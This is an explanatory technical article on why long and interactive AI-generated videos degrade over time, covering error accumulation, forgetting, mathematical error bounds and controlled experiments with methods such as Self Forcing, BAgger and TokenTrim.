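# Error accumulation and drift in minute-long and interactive generated video

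## How long videos are generated piece by piece, and how they fail

A video generation model is a neural network that produces video from a written description (a prompt), a still image, or a stream of commands such as key presses. Most of these models make short clips. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical output at 5 to 10 seconds, and Google's November 2026 generator stops at 15, according to Leon in *Google Upgrades Its AI Video Generator to Make 15 Second Clips*. To make a video of a minute or more, developers usually have the model generate a short piece, then generate the next piece from the one before, and repeat this for as long as they want. But a flaw in one piece becomes part of the input for the next, so videos made this way tend to get worse as they run. Error accumulation is the process by which mistakes in earlier frames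 cause or enlarge mistakes in later ones. Drift is the visible result, such as colours that slowly turn garish or a face that becomes someone else's.

### From noise to frames

Current video generators are mostly diffusion models. To train one, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real footage and adjust a network until it can tell the noise from the picture. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version in which each training example is zₖ = (1 − k)z₀ + kε, where z₀ is the clean video, ε is random noise, and k runs from 0 (all video) to 1 (all noise). The network learns the direction from the video to the noise, ε − z₀. To make a new video, it starts with pure noise at k = 1 and moves back to k = 0 in small steps. A second model that links images to descriptions steers each step toward the prompt,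 as El País' *¿Cómo hace la IA para generar video?* explains.

The network usually works on compressed video instead of pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the video so that one "latent" frame represents several ordinary frames, as *Online Temporal Rotations for 2 Bit KV-Cache Quantization in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. Once the latents are free of noise, the autoencoder's second half, the decoder, turns them back into ordinary frames, as Wu and colleagues explain.

 

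To keep frames consistent with one another, most models use a transformer, a type of network whose attention operation compares every small patch of the clip with every other patch, in both earlier and later frames. This makes short clips coherent, but the number of comparisons is a large part of why the clips are short. Zhang and Agrawala (2025), in *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation*, count about 1,560 patches in each latent frame at 480p, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the total number of patches. A minute of video is 12 times as long as a five-second clip, so it takes 144 times as many comparisons. The user also can't watch any of the video until all of it has been generated. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, report that a whole-clip model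 took 219 seconds to generate a 128-frame video, while their sequential model showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds.

### One chunk after another

Autoregressive generation means making a video in order, with each new piece conditioned on pieces the model has already generated. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Frames the Future*, write it as a product:

p(y₁, …, y_N | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | y₁, c) × … × p(y_N | y₁, …, y_N₋₁, c)

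Each y is one piece, and c is the prompt or other instruction. The model generates the first piece from the prompt alone, the second from the prompt and the first piece, and so on. A complete run is called a rollout, and its length is called the horizon.

A piece is usually a chunk, the group of frames that the model produces in one step. The model refines all the frames in a chunk from noise together, and each chunk can influence only later ones. Chunk sizes vary a good deal. *Learning-to-Memorize* (2026) gives three latent frames as typical, *WorldCrafter* (2026) describes a model with chunks of 33 ordinary frames, and the game model in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) produces two frames per step.

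Earlier chunks affect a new one through stored attention data. For each patch of a finished chunk, every attention layer computes a key, used to measure how relevant that patch is to the one being generated, and a value, the content the layer passes on if the patch is relevant. The model stores both in a key-value cache so it does not have to process the old frames again. In the streaming models that *Custom Forcing* (2026) covers, earlier frames affect later ones only through this cache, and the model never revises a finished chunk.

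The cache grows with every chunk and, for minute-long videos, soon exceeds the memory of a graphics processor, so designers limit its size. The context window is the set of earlier frames that a model can still use when it generates the next chunk. In the common rolling version, the oldest chunk is dropped when a new one is added. *ReelCache* (2026) illustrates this with a window of three chunks. Some designs also permanently keep a few early frames as a fixed reference, called an attention sink. *RAR* (2026) gives the window's duration in seconds as T = (N − 1)/f for N frames at f frames per second, so 81 frames at 16 frames per second cover 5 seconds.

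A 60-second video at 16 frames per second has 960 frames, so a model that generates 16-frame chunks needs 60 successive steps to make it. A flaw in the first chunk could be passed on at any of the 59 later steps. If the model's window holds the previous three chunks, only steps 2, 3 and 4 use the flawed chunk directly. Chunks 2 to 4 may have copied the flaw, however, and in the remaining 56 steps it can be passed on only through such copies. When the model generates the last second of the video, its window covers about the previous three seconds.

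The number of steps depends on the chunk size. The same minute would take 30 steps with 33-frame chunks and 480 with two-frame chunks. Each step can pass on a flaw, but the flaw does not necessarily grow, because a later step may weaken it.

### Videos with a plan and videos without one

When a user prompts a one-minute film, the model can in principle generate its parts in any order, because nobody has watched any of it yet. One of Zhang and Agrawala's methods generates the beginning and the end first and then fills the gap. Another works backward from the end toward an image that the user supplied, so that each step approaches a picture known to be good. They report that drift appeared only when the model had access to past frames alone, and that even a single future frame removed it. That is a strong claim from one set of experiments, and they call the underlying cause of drift an open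 problem.

An interactive world model, a video model that generates the next frames in response to a user's commands, such as key presses or camera moves, cannot use information from the future in this way. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines each new observation as a sample that depends on the history so far, the newest action and any further condition, such as text. The next action does not exist until the user makes it. The model also cannot correct frames the user has already seen, so it has to continue from them.

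According to *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (2026), a model that works frame by frame can react in the next frame, while a model that works in larger chunks runs faster and more smoothly but responds later. In *WorldCrafter*, one key press requests a 33-frame chunk whose camera path is then fixed. At the demo's 10 frames per second, a player who changes direction just after a chunk has started may wait more than three seconds to see the change.

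### What goes wrong

Quality drift appears in a video's colour, sharpness and artefacts. Chang and colleagues show a commercial model's 30-second video becoming too sharp and too saturated as it runs. Longer videos can fail more completely. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) includes a 240-second comparison in which an earlier method's scene of a candle and a creature breaks down into blocks of colour.

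The same comparison includes a clear case of identity drift, in which a person or object changes. A video of a kangaroo in a disco repeatedly failed to preserve both the kangaroo's identity and the stage around it. Researchers chose these examples to show a rival method at a disadvantage, so the examples show what the failures look like but not how common they are.

One failure appears only when the camera leaves a scene and returns to it. The camera pans away from a room and back, and the room has a different layout, even though every pair of neighbouring frames may look smooth. Wu and colleagues use this case to separate temporal coherence, where each frame agrees with the next, from world consistency, where a single possible world could account for all the frames. A video can have either without the other. An ordinary film cut, for example, breaks temporal coherence but preserves world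 consistency.

Physical errors are easiest to spot in bodies. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* (2025) gives the example of a runner who looks lifelike at first but whose legs later flail in unnatural directions.

Missed commands occur only in interactive video. For example, a player presses the key for a left turn, but the view keeps moving straight ahead well after any delay from the current chunk has passed. In a related failure, the model carries out the command but the effect later disappears. Chen and colleagues mention an opened door that reverts to closed.

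The last failure is freezing. For example, a pedestrian walks more and more slowly until the video is almost a still image. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* lists stagnant motion and collapse to static frames as forms of drift. Freezing is awkward to detect because colours and faces stay the same in a still image, so other symptoms of drift don't appear.

None of these symptoms is enough to identify its cause. Chen and colleagues warn that failures that look like missing memory can also come from a poor model of motion, faulty handling of commands, or rendering.

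### Error accumulation and forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of content that has left the context window. It requires no earlier mistake. Chang and colleagues describe a girl who has her back to the camera in the most recent clip. If the model draws only on that clip, it has no information about her face and has to generate a new one when she turns round. The new face may be flawless but belong to a different girl, just as a sharp, well-lit picture may show the wrong room.

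Errors can accumulate even when earlier frames remain available to the model. *WorldCrafter* directly addresses forgetting by retrieving earlier frames when the camera returns to a place. But its history consists of chunks the model generated, and small errors in them can gradually change the look of a scene the user has already visited. If a room looks different when the camera returns, its earlier frames may have dropped out of the context window, or they may still be available but contain errors.

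Terms differ between papers. Chang and colleagues call the fading of earlier content "attribute drift". Zhang and Agrawala use "drifting" only for the decline in visual quality and equate it with exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real past frames and generating from the model's own imperfect ones.

Distinguishing forgetting from drift matters in practice because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Zhang and Agrawala argue that stronger dependence on earlier frames makes a first mistake less likely but carries any mistake forward faster. Weakening that dependence, for example by adding noise to the earlier frames, interrupts the errors but worsens forgetting.

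### What this means for someone checking a video

In *Gemini passe de 10 à 15 secondes en vidéo*, Thomas advises users of Google's 15-second clips to compare the start with the end and look for a garment, object or face that has changed. This is sensible for a lasting change in a short clip, but it would miss a lot in the 60-step example. If legs bend the wrong way for half a second, the error takes up only 8 of 960 frames, so both ends of the video can look normal and a score averaged over all frames would hardly change. Checking the first 10 seconds covers only 10 of the 60 steps, and most of the opportunities for error to build up come later.

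Length alone doesn't reliably show whether a model keeps places consistent either. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) reports more than an hour of continuous generation without loss of quality. That result concerns picture quality, which a model could maintain while replacing every room the user leaves. A reviewer can check for such replacements only in footage where the camera returns to a place it has left.

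## What mathematical analysis says about how errors grow

### Exposure bias

During training, a video model learns to continue real frames, but in use it continues frames it generated itself. Because of this mismatch, called exposure bias, the model gets little or no training in continuing a slightly damaged video.

The problem is older than video generation. A network that writes a sentence word by word usually trains on the correct earlier words, a procedure called teacher forcing, but must continue from its own words when it generates text. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the classic remedy, scheduled sampling, to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues. Scheduled sampling gradually replaces the correct inputs with the network's own predictions during training.

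Imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, has the same weakness. Recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of a car halfway off the road, so a program trained on them may not have learned to recover from a slip. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error from such slips can grow with the square of the task's length.

The argument is easy to apply to video. Suppose that a model with a clean history makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that it never recovers from one. A mistake at the first of n steps spoils n steps, a mistake at the next spoils n − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

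ε × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = ε × n(n + 1)/2

For ε = 0.001, this gives about 1.8 spoiled steps in a 60-step video and 7.3 in a 120-step one, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of spoiled steps. If the model always recovered at the next step, the figures would be 0.06 and 0.12. The number grows roughly with the square of the length because the model fails to recover from errors, and a model trained only on clean histories has not been trained to recover.

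### A recurrence for the size of an error

Most errors in a video vary in degree, such as a colour that is slightly too warm and then gets a little warmer. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris, 2026) derives a rule for errors of this kind in networks that simulate physical systems such as fluids, where each state has only one correct next state. The rule is a useful starting point for video, although a scene can have many acceptable continuations.

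Let x(n) be the true state after n steps and y(n) the model's version of it. The true system moves from one state to the next by a rule f, and the model has learned an approximation F. The error e(n) is the distance between x(n) and y(n). Two assumptions are needed. Applied to a true state, F is wrong by at most ε. Applied to two different states, F multiplies the distance between them by at most L. The next error then splits into two parts:

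f(x(n)) − F(y(n)) = [f(x(n)) − F(x(n))] + [F(x(n)) − F(y(n))]

The first bracket is the new error, which is at most ε. The second is the old error after the model has passed it on, which is at most L·e(n). Therefore

e(n+1) ≤ L·e(n) + ε

If the starting state is correct, repeating this n times gives e(n) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). The right-hand side equals nε when L = 1, and ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. The error bounds below use ε = 0.001 and illustrative values of L. Sixty steps correspond to the one-minute video in one-second chunks described earlier.

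| L | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1.05 | 0.35 | 7.0 |

When L is below 1, the model shrinks old errors and the total levels off at ε/(1 − L), here 0.02. When L is above 1, the total grows exponentially, and better accuracy at each step delays that growth only slightly. At L = 1.05, a model with half the error per step reaches the same ceiling of 0.35 only about 14 steps later.

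So a model's accuracy over one step can be a poor guide to its accuracy over many. In one simulation, of convection in a heated fluid, Sankaran and colleagues compare their network of 9.5 million parameters with Walrus, a physics model with 1.2 billion. The one-step errors, scaled to the variation in the data, are almost the same, at 0.0065 for the small network and 0.0059 for Walrus. Over the first 20 steps of a rollout, the average error is 1.44 for the small network and 0.10 for Walrus. In terms of the recurrence, the two models have similar values of ε and probably very different values of L.

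### Why chaos limits prediction

Some systems amplify errors by themselves. In a chaotic system, the distance between two almost identical states grows roughly as e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant called the leading Lyapunov exponent. A model that follows such a system accurately has to reproduce this growth. Sankaran and colleagues conclude that the model's L can't be lower than e^(λΔt), where Δt is the time covered by one step.

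With one-second steps, a floor of 1.05 means that differences double about every 14 seconds. Changing the chunk size doesn't slow this growth. Half-second chunks bring L closer to 1, but the model then takes twice as many steps, so the amplification over a minute is still e^(60λ).

A model can get below the floor only by being less accurate. In the extreme case, a model that ignores its history and always outputs the same picture has L = 0 and a large ε. Sankaran and colleagues found a milder tradeoff when they fine-tuned a network on its own rollouts. On a turbulence test, scheduled sampling lowered the median error over steps 27 to 56 from 1.02 to 0.87 but raised the median one-step error from 0.147 to 0.151.

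How far the chaos limit applies to video depends on what the video is for. If a robot uses a world model to predict where a particular falling object will land, the limit applies in full. Someone watching generated smoke has no real smoke to compare it with, so any plausible motion is acceptable. For that use, it makes more sense to evaluate a model by comparing the range of videos it generates with the range of real ones.

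### Comparing distributions of videos

In *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this comparison using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over samples x from P. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are common under P.

Their framework, Meta-ARVDM, is a general description that covers most autoregressive video diffusion models. At each step the model takes a window of noisy frames, removes some or all of the noise, outputs the frames that are now clean and adds fresh noise at the end of the window. It may also consult finished earlier frames, called reference frames. The error has four sources:

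- **Noise initialisation.** Generation starts from pure noise, but real footage with noise added always keeps a trace of the original. This error shrinks exponentially as training uses more noise.
- **Score estimation.** The network's estimate of how to remove noise is imperfect.
- **Discretisation.** The model removes noise in a limited number of jumps instead of continuously.
- **Memory bottleneck.** The model can't use information from the past that is missing from its current input.

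Models that generate a whole clip at once have the first three errors too. The memory bottleneck is specific to autoregressive generation.

Write S for the error of the initial frames, A for the sum of noise, score and discretisation errors in one later step, and M(k) for the memory bottleneck at step k. After K steps, the bounds are

whole video: KL(real‖generated) ≲ S + K·A + M(1) + … + M(K)

late clip alone: KL(real‖generated) ≲ S + K·A

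The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The proof assumes that pixel or latent values have an upper limit and that the ideal denoising direction changes smoothly between similar noisy videos. It also assumes that the network's error in estimating this direction, averaged over real footage, stays below a fixed level, so the bounds depend on the network being accurate on real histories.

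The late-clip bound rises by the same amount at every step, as the recurrence does when L = 1. This is compatible with the exponential growth above because the bound applies to the KL divergence between distributions, not the distance between individual paths. Sending two distributions through the same process can't increase the KL divergence between them, even when the process is chaotic and drives individual paths apart. Each step therefore adds new error without magnifying the old errors.

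Wang and colleagues took 16-frame clips from successive points in the output of four systems and computed the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real clips. The distance grew as the videos went on, which is consistent with a steady worsening but doesn't establish that it is linear.

### The memory bottleneck

Wang and colleagues define the bottleneck at step k as a conditional mutual information:

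M(k) = I(Output(k); Past(k) | Input(k))

M(k) is the amount of information the past would add about the next frames, given the model's input. If the input contains everything relevant, M(k) is zero. The paper's example comes from Oasis, a 2024 model that generates a game world. When the camera tilts up until only sky is visible and then back down, stone walls have turned into a shoreline, because frames of sky contain almost no information about what was on the ground.

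Suppose a room has a red wall in half of all videos and a blue wall in the other half. The camera looks up until only the ceiling remains in the model's input, so the model has to guess the wall's colour when the camera comes back down. Real footage contains two combinations, red–red and blue–blue, each with probability 1/2, while the model produces all four combinations, each with probability 1/4. The KL divergence for the whole video and the memory bottleneck are both exactly log 2, or about 0.69.

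But in the clips after the camera returns, taken alone, half the walls are red and half are blue, just as in real footage, so the late-clip error is zero. The bottleneck therefore appears in the bound for the whole video but not in the bound for late clips, and a score that compares late clips with real clips can miss forgetting completely.

Wang and colleagues call the bottleneck unavoidable, which is true in a restricted sense. Their proof uses three variables with two possible values each, standing for past, input and output. The learner receives examples of past and input together, and of input and output together, but never of past and output together. They then construct two cases that produce the same data, although the output depends on the past in only one of them. No learner can tell the cases apart, however many examples it has. In at least one case, its estimate will be wrong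 at least half the time, by an amount that grows with the square of the conditional mutual information.

The result applies to learners that never train on both ends of a dependency in the same clip. It doesn't rule out success for a model that trains on clips long enough to show both the first view of the wall and the return to it, and that can still access the first view when the camera returns.

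Supplying past frames as references helps by moving information from the past into the input. Wang and colleagues prove that this can never increase the bottleneck, and the same holds for a compressed summary of the past. The late-clip bound is less settled, because the published proof covers only models without reference frames, in which partly denoised frames carry information from step to step. Wang and colleagues write that the general case follows with more complicated calculations, which they omit. The general case includes models that generate a chunk from finished earlier chunks. These models use their own output as reference frames, so an old error can re-enter the input directly.

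### Memory against error in two games

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on DMLab, a set of 3D mazes, and on Minecraft. Their models generated 16 frames at a time in response to actions. In the retrieval tests, they supplied real past frames and checked whether the model could use them to reproduce a place. For DMLab, they counted the result as a success when features such as the wall colour, floor colour and pictures on the wall matched.

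The best design placed the past frames in front of the ones to be generated. With 16 past frames, it retrieved 52% of scenes from the last 16 frames and 3% of those from 16 to 48 frames back. With 48 past frames, it retrieved 32% of scenes from 16 to 48 frames back, but none from further back. With 112, it retrieved 23% of scenes from 48 to 112 frames back. In Minecraft, similarity to the correct scene also fell sharply beyond the end of the memory.

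These results support the theory's claim that a model can't recover missing information, but they also show that giving a model the information doesn't guarantee that it will retrieve it. Even the best design failed on about half the most recent scenes, and a design that fed in 112 past frames through a separate attention module retrieved none.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues compressed 48 past frames into a smaller memory. They measured how quickly the generated video diverged from the real one using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixels match better. The table shows how much PSNR fell between the first 16 generated frames and frames 48 to 64. The retrieval column shows the average of two success rates, one for scenes up to 16 frames back and one for scenes 16 to 48 frames back.

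| Memory size (frames) | DMLab retrieval | DMLab PSNR fall (dB) | Minecraft PSNR fall (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 2.36 | 4.96 |
| 16 | 31% | 2.75 | 5.49 |
| 32 | 36% | 3.63 | 5.63 |
| 48 | 37% | 3.76 | 5.99 |

Retrieval was better with more memory, but decay was faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that extracts more information from past frames also picks up more of their noise. Zhang and Agrawala similarly argue that stronger dependence on earlier frames reduces forgetting but spreads mistakes.

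However, the evidence is thin because it comes from four memory sizes in one design, over rollouts of only 64 frames. PSNR also falls when a generated video differs from the recorded one in plausible ways, so the figures reflect both visible damage and harmless differences.

### Accuracy on the model's own histories

The bounds above rely on accuracy on real histories, which is what ordinary training provides. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *AAD-1*, prove a companion result for histories that the model generates itself. Let p be the distribution of real videos and q the distribution of generated ones. At each step t, the model chooses the next piece from q(t), while p(t) is the distribution of real continuations of the same history. Suppose that KL(q(t)‖p(t)), averaged over histories drawn from the model, is at most ε at every step. Then after n steps

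KL(q‖p) ≤ nε

The proof starts from the fact that both distributions are products of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. KL(q‖p) is the average of this sum over generated videos. The term for step t doesn't depend on later steps, so its average is KL(q(t)‖p(t)) averaged over the model's own histories. Each of these n averages is at most ε, so KL(q‖p) is at most nε.

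With ε = 0.001, the bound over sixty steps is 0.06. The squared growth in the imitation argument doesn't arise here because the condition is much stricter. The model must be accurate after its own mistakes as well as before them, so a model that never recovers would fail the condition. This result is the main theoretical reason to expect self-rollout training, in which a model trains on histories it has generated, to help.

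In one place, Li and colleagues overstate this result by citing it as proof that certain discriminators, networks that learn to tell real videos from generated ones, "suffer from linear error accumulation". The result applies to generators, and it gives an upper bound on their error without showing that any generator reaches it.

The condition also has to hold for the entire rollout. Li and colleagues trained their generator on five-second clips. An automatic score for the consistency of the main subject fell from 94.3 in five-second videos to 84.3 in 20-second ones. They warn that long rollouts may drift as errors accumulate, and suggest training on longer videos.

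### States that no training data contain

You et al. argue that rollout training has a different kind of limit. They study planners, programs that use a world model to simulate many possible action sequences and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Some sequences lead to states unlike anything in the training data. The model may wrongly predict success there, and the planner will then choose that sequence because of the error. According to their theorem, rollout training reduces errors around familiar states but not around these unfamiliar ones, which are missing from both ordinary and rollout training.

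The conclusion follows if the states are missing from both. In self-rollout training for video, a model generates damaged frames and learns from them, so its training includes some states that no real footage contains. The argument then applies to states the training rollouts never reach, which might include damage that appears only after several minutes or after an unusual series of key presses.

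The theorem gets mixed support from You and colleagues' own experiments. It predicts that rollout training leaves the planner's success rate unchanged. On a navigation task the rates were close, at 88.7% with rollout training and 88.0% without. On PushT, an object-pushing task, they were 91.3% with it and 84.7% without. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the researchers attribute part of the PushT gap to one weak run.

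They also compared ways to test a model. Prediction error on recorded expert data had almost no correlation with the planner's success (0.02), while a measure of how well predictions matched reality in the states the planner actually reached had a correlation of 0.62. The models were small, covered simple tasks, and predicted compact internal states instead of pictures.

### The limits of the bounds

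Nearly all of these results are upper bounds. They limit how fast error can grow under certain conditions, but don't show that it must grow. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound only for the memory bottleneck, and list one for error accumulation as future work. So the mathematics allows for a model that runs indefinitely without getting worse, for example one with L below 1. Whether a given model behaves this way has to be measured.

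Distance from the true distribution also doesn't measure how visible errors are. If every generated frame had a flaw that viewers couldn't see but that never occurs in real footage, the KL divergence would be infinite. Its value also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose one real video in 20 is almost still, and a model generates only such videos. KL(generated‖real), which Li and colleagues bound, is then log 20, or about 3. KL(real‖generated), which Wang and colleagues use, is infinite because the model never produces the other 95% of real videos.

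A model that sometimes collapses reverses this. Suppose each of its videos has a 1% chance at each step of turning permanently into blocks of colour, and is otherwise perfect. After 60 steps, 45% of the videos have collapsed. KL(generated‖real) is infinite, since real footage never does this, but KL(real‖generated) is only 0.60. That is less than the 0.69 for the room whose wall may change colour, though most viewers would consider the collapse far worse.

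## Controlled experiments on what causes drift and what reduces it

Developers can test an explanation of drift by changing one part of a system and comparing long videos made with and without the change. Many recent experiments start from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Wan 2.1, which generates five-second clips. Their results are therefore easier to compare, but much of the evidence comes from one small model.

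### Noise on past frames

An early remedy came from GameNGen, a 2024 model by Google researchers that simulates the shooter game Doom. During training, the researchers added a random amount of noise to the past frames and gave the model the noise level, so that it learned to continue from damaged frames. In one demonstration where the player stood still for 50 frames, the picture decayed quickly after 20 to 30 frames without the noise training but stayed stable with it.

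Random noise imitates drift poorly, though, because it changes each value independently, while a drifting video may become too saturated everywhere at once. Diffusion Forcing, another training method from 2024, gives every frame its own random noise level and so also trains on damaged histories. *BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained this way to generate 50-second videos, once from clean past frames and once with a little noise added to them. It measured drift as the score of a video's first fifth minus its average score. Imaging quality, an automatic score that penalises flaws such as blur, fell by 7.3 points with clean frames and 12.3 with noisy ones. Both runs used the same network, so the result is evidence against adding noise during generation but doesn't show how much the noise in training had helped.

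### Training on the model's own rollouts

Self-rollout training replaces artificial damage with the model's own. The best-known version is Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains a fast sequential model, the student, with the help of a whole-clip model, the teacher:

1. The student receives a prompt and generates the first chunk from noise in four steps.
2. It stores the chunk's keys and values in its cache and generates the next chunk from them, exactly as in use. It continues until it has a five-second video.
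3. The training program adds noise to the finished video. The teacher estimates which changes would make the noisy video more probable as one of its own. A second network makes the same estimate for the student's videos.
4. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction in which the student's video should change, and the program adjusts the student's weights accordingly.

The procedure doesn't need a correct continuation for each damaged history, because the teacher's estimate applies to the whole video. It reduces KL(student‖teacher), and this direction of the divergence only lightly penalizes a model for producing a narrow range of videos. A student can therefore do fairly well by favouring videos with little movement. This may partly explain why the long Self Forcing videos that Po and colleagues studied began with sharp frames but gradually lost motion until they were almost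 static.

CausVid, the sequential model from Yin and colleagues, also learns from a whole-clip teacher but trains without Self Forcing's self-rollouts, so comparing the two comes close to testing self-rollouts alone. In *Prospective Forcing*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained both from the same base model and generated 30-second videos from 200 prompts. Drift, measured with an automatic image-quality score, was 9.0 for CausVid and 6.2 for Self Forcing.

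Self Forcing's advantage over CausVid may not last in longer videos. *Pyramid Forcing* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models at 30 and 60 seconds. At the longer length, average imaging quality fell from 70.7 to 64.3 for Self Forcing, but only from 66.1 to 65.5 for CausVid, which was then slightly ahead. A student model that trains by generating five seconds of video at a time is never trained on errors that take half a minute to build up.

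Self-rollout training did worse on driving videos. In *DCARL*, Ouyang, Teng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on driving footage and measured the Fréchet Video Distance from real footage in each quarter of a 32-second video. Between the first eight seconds and the last eight, the distance rose from 534 to 4,184 for Self Forcing, which trains on self-rollouts, and from 391 to 1,067 for Diffusion Forcing, which doesn't. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result rules out the claim that self-rollout training always reduces drift.

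Longer training rollouts are an obvious remedy for drift, but the teacher handles only short clips. *Self-Forcing++*, by Cui, Wu and colleagues, therefore has the student generate a long video, samples short segments from it and uses the teacher to correct them. If a segment from the third minute is washed out, the teacher's estimate can still push it toward better colours, because the teacher only has to handle a short clip. With more computing power, the student generated videos of up to 4 minutes and 15 seconds, more than 50 times as long as the baseline model's. This was 99.9% of the maximum length allowed by the base model's position codes, which mark each frame's place in time.

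The teacher receives only one short segment at a time, so it cannot correct changes that are noticeable only across segments. If a person's face changes slowly between the first minute and the third, for example, each segment may look normal. The method is therefore better suited to correcting quality drift than slow identity drift or forgetting.

### Training on mistakes

BAgger takes its name and general idea from DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert shows the correct action in situations that the learner reached through its own mistakes. In driving, for example, a human can steer the car back to the middle of the lane. Nobody can redraw a drifting video frame by frame, so Po and colleagues replace the expert's corrections by playing the drifting video backwards.

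The model first extends a real chunk by six more, which usually get worse. The order of the frames is then reversed, so the video begins with the worst chunk and ends with the real one. The model receives the first four chunks of the reversed video as its history and learns to generate the last three. The model generated two of these three itself, but early in the rollout, so they had less time to degrade.

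Each round adds 27,000 such videos to 55,000 real clips. Po and colleagues then retrain from the base model for the same 16,000 steps and use the new model to generate the next round's mistakes. The table gives results for 50-second videos. "Motion" is dynamic degree, a score for the amount of movement.

| Training | Fall in aesthetic score | Fall in imaging quality | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 5.12 | 7.34 | 81.3 |
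| BAgger, round 1 | 4.84 | 11.83 | 61.7 |
| BAgger, round 2 | 3.79 | 5.92 | 80.5 |
| BAgger, round 3 | 3.29 | 3.57 | 76.6 |

After three rounds, imaging quality fell about half as much as with real clips only. Motion was only slightly lower, so the improvement didn't come from freezing the video. The base model, the real footage and the number of training steps were the same throughout, which makes this some of the most direct evidence that exposure bias causes drift. The changes in colour also support this. The model trained on real clips produced badly oversaturated colours after 30 seconds, and the next model, trained to correct this, went too far and produced faded ones. The second round, which included examples of the new error, brought the colours closer to normal.

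The first round also shows that training a model to correct one kind of damage can lead it to make another, which it hasn't been trained to correct. Po and colleagues suggest that a few rounds don't cover all the states a drifting video can reach, and they still see drift over very long horizons.

The method assumes that a reversed video is also a valid video. This is reasonable for a person walking, since people can walk backwards, but not for milk being poured, which would rise out of the cup and back into the jug. Po and colleagues add a note to the prompt that the video runs in reverse, which should help the model distinguish the two directions. But users seldom ask for reversed videos, so the method helps them only to the extent that the model applies what it learned to ordinary prompts. The table shows that the model does recover colour and sharpness with ordinary prompts. The scores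 don't measure whether the training makes motion less physically realistic, for example by making spilled liquid more likely to flow uphill.

EPFL's *New AI system pushes the time limits of generative video* (2026) describes a way to train a video model to recover from its own errors. The researchers have the model generate a video, measure how its images differ from the ones it should have produced, and store these differences. They feed the stored errors back in during later training, and the model learns to return to clear images from a damaged start. Alexandre Alahi, who heads the laboratory, compares this to training a pilot in turbulent weather instead of a clear sky.

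Stable Video Infinity, which uses error recycling, can generate videos of several minutes or longer. EPFL says the method essentially eliminates drift, but its article gives no measurement of how much remains. Po and colleagues point out that the work covers only models that generate all the frames of a clip together from a starting image, so it doesn't directly show what error recycling would do for a model that streams video chunk by chunk.

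### Damage in the stored history

Other experiments keep the model's weights fixed and change the past frames it can use. If drift falls, those frames must be at least part of the cause.

*StableWorld* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) first measured the distance between frames in long static scenes generated by two interactive game models, Matrix-Game 2.0 and Oasis. Neighbouring frames hardly differed, but frames 10 or 20 apart differed noticeably more, so the small changes were adding up instead of cancelling out. When the camera later moved to a new view, the accumulated errors carried over and eventually ruined that view too.

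According to Yang and colleagues, scenes are especially likely to collapse when they change little for a long time. This may be because the model keeps copying the same content, with little new material to replace it. But their distance measurements cover only static scenes, so they don't show that frequent change protects a video. In *DCARL*, the driving videos changed constantly, and those from the sequential models still degraded badly.

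Yang and colleagues then enlarged Matrix-Game's context window from 9 frames to 36 and 90, and later frames stayed closer to the first one. A 9-frame window that always included the first three frames gave much of the same benefit. The larger windows apparently helped because they still contained clean early frames, rather than because they held more frames.

*TokenTrim* (Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues, 2026) removes damage from the cache more selectively. It compares each new group of frames with the previous one, position by position. If the 10% of positions that changed most have changed by an unusually large amount, it deletes them from the cache and generates the group again. On 30-second videos, this raised an overall automatic score from 75.1 to 79.7 for Rolling Forcing, a sequential model that refines several chunks together, and from 75.9 to 81.8 for Self Forcing.

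Not all of that gain comes from deleting damage. Shaulov and colleagues also used a separate technique to improve the first group of frames, and without it the score for Rolling Forcing was 77.3. The second attempt may also help by replacing an unusually bad group with one that is likely to be more typical. The method could mistake fast movement for damage, because it measures only the size of the change, but viewers preferred the motion in TokenTrim's version of Rolling Forcing in 30% of comparisons and the original's in 10%.

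### Does colour or detail decay first?

In *FreqForcing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside Self Forcing when it runs far beyond five seconds. They used the first 81 frames of each video as a standard and split the later frames into coarse and fine components. The coarse component within frames, which covers large areas of colour and light, steadily worsened. Rapid changes between frames increased as the video began to flicker, then decreased as it became almost still.

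The outputs of several attention operations inside the network also grew larger as the video went on. Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which damaged keys and values distort the attention output, and the distorted output produces the next chunk's keys and values.

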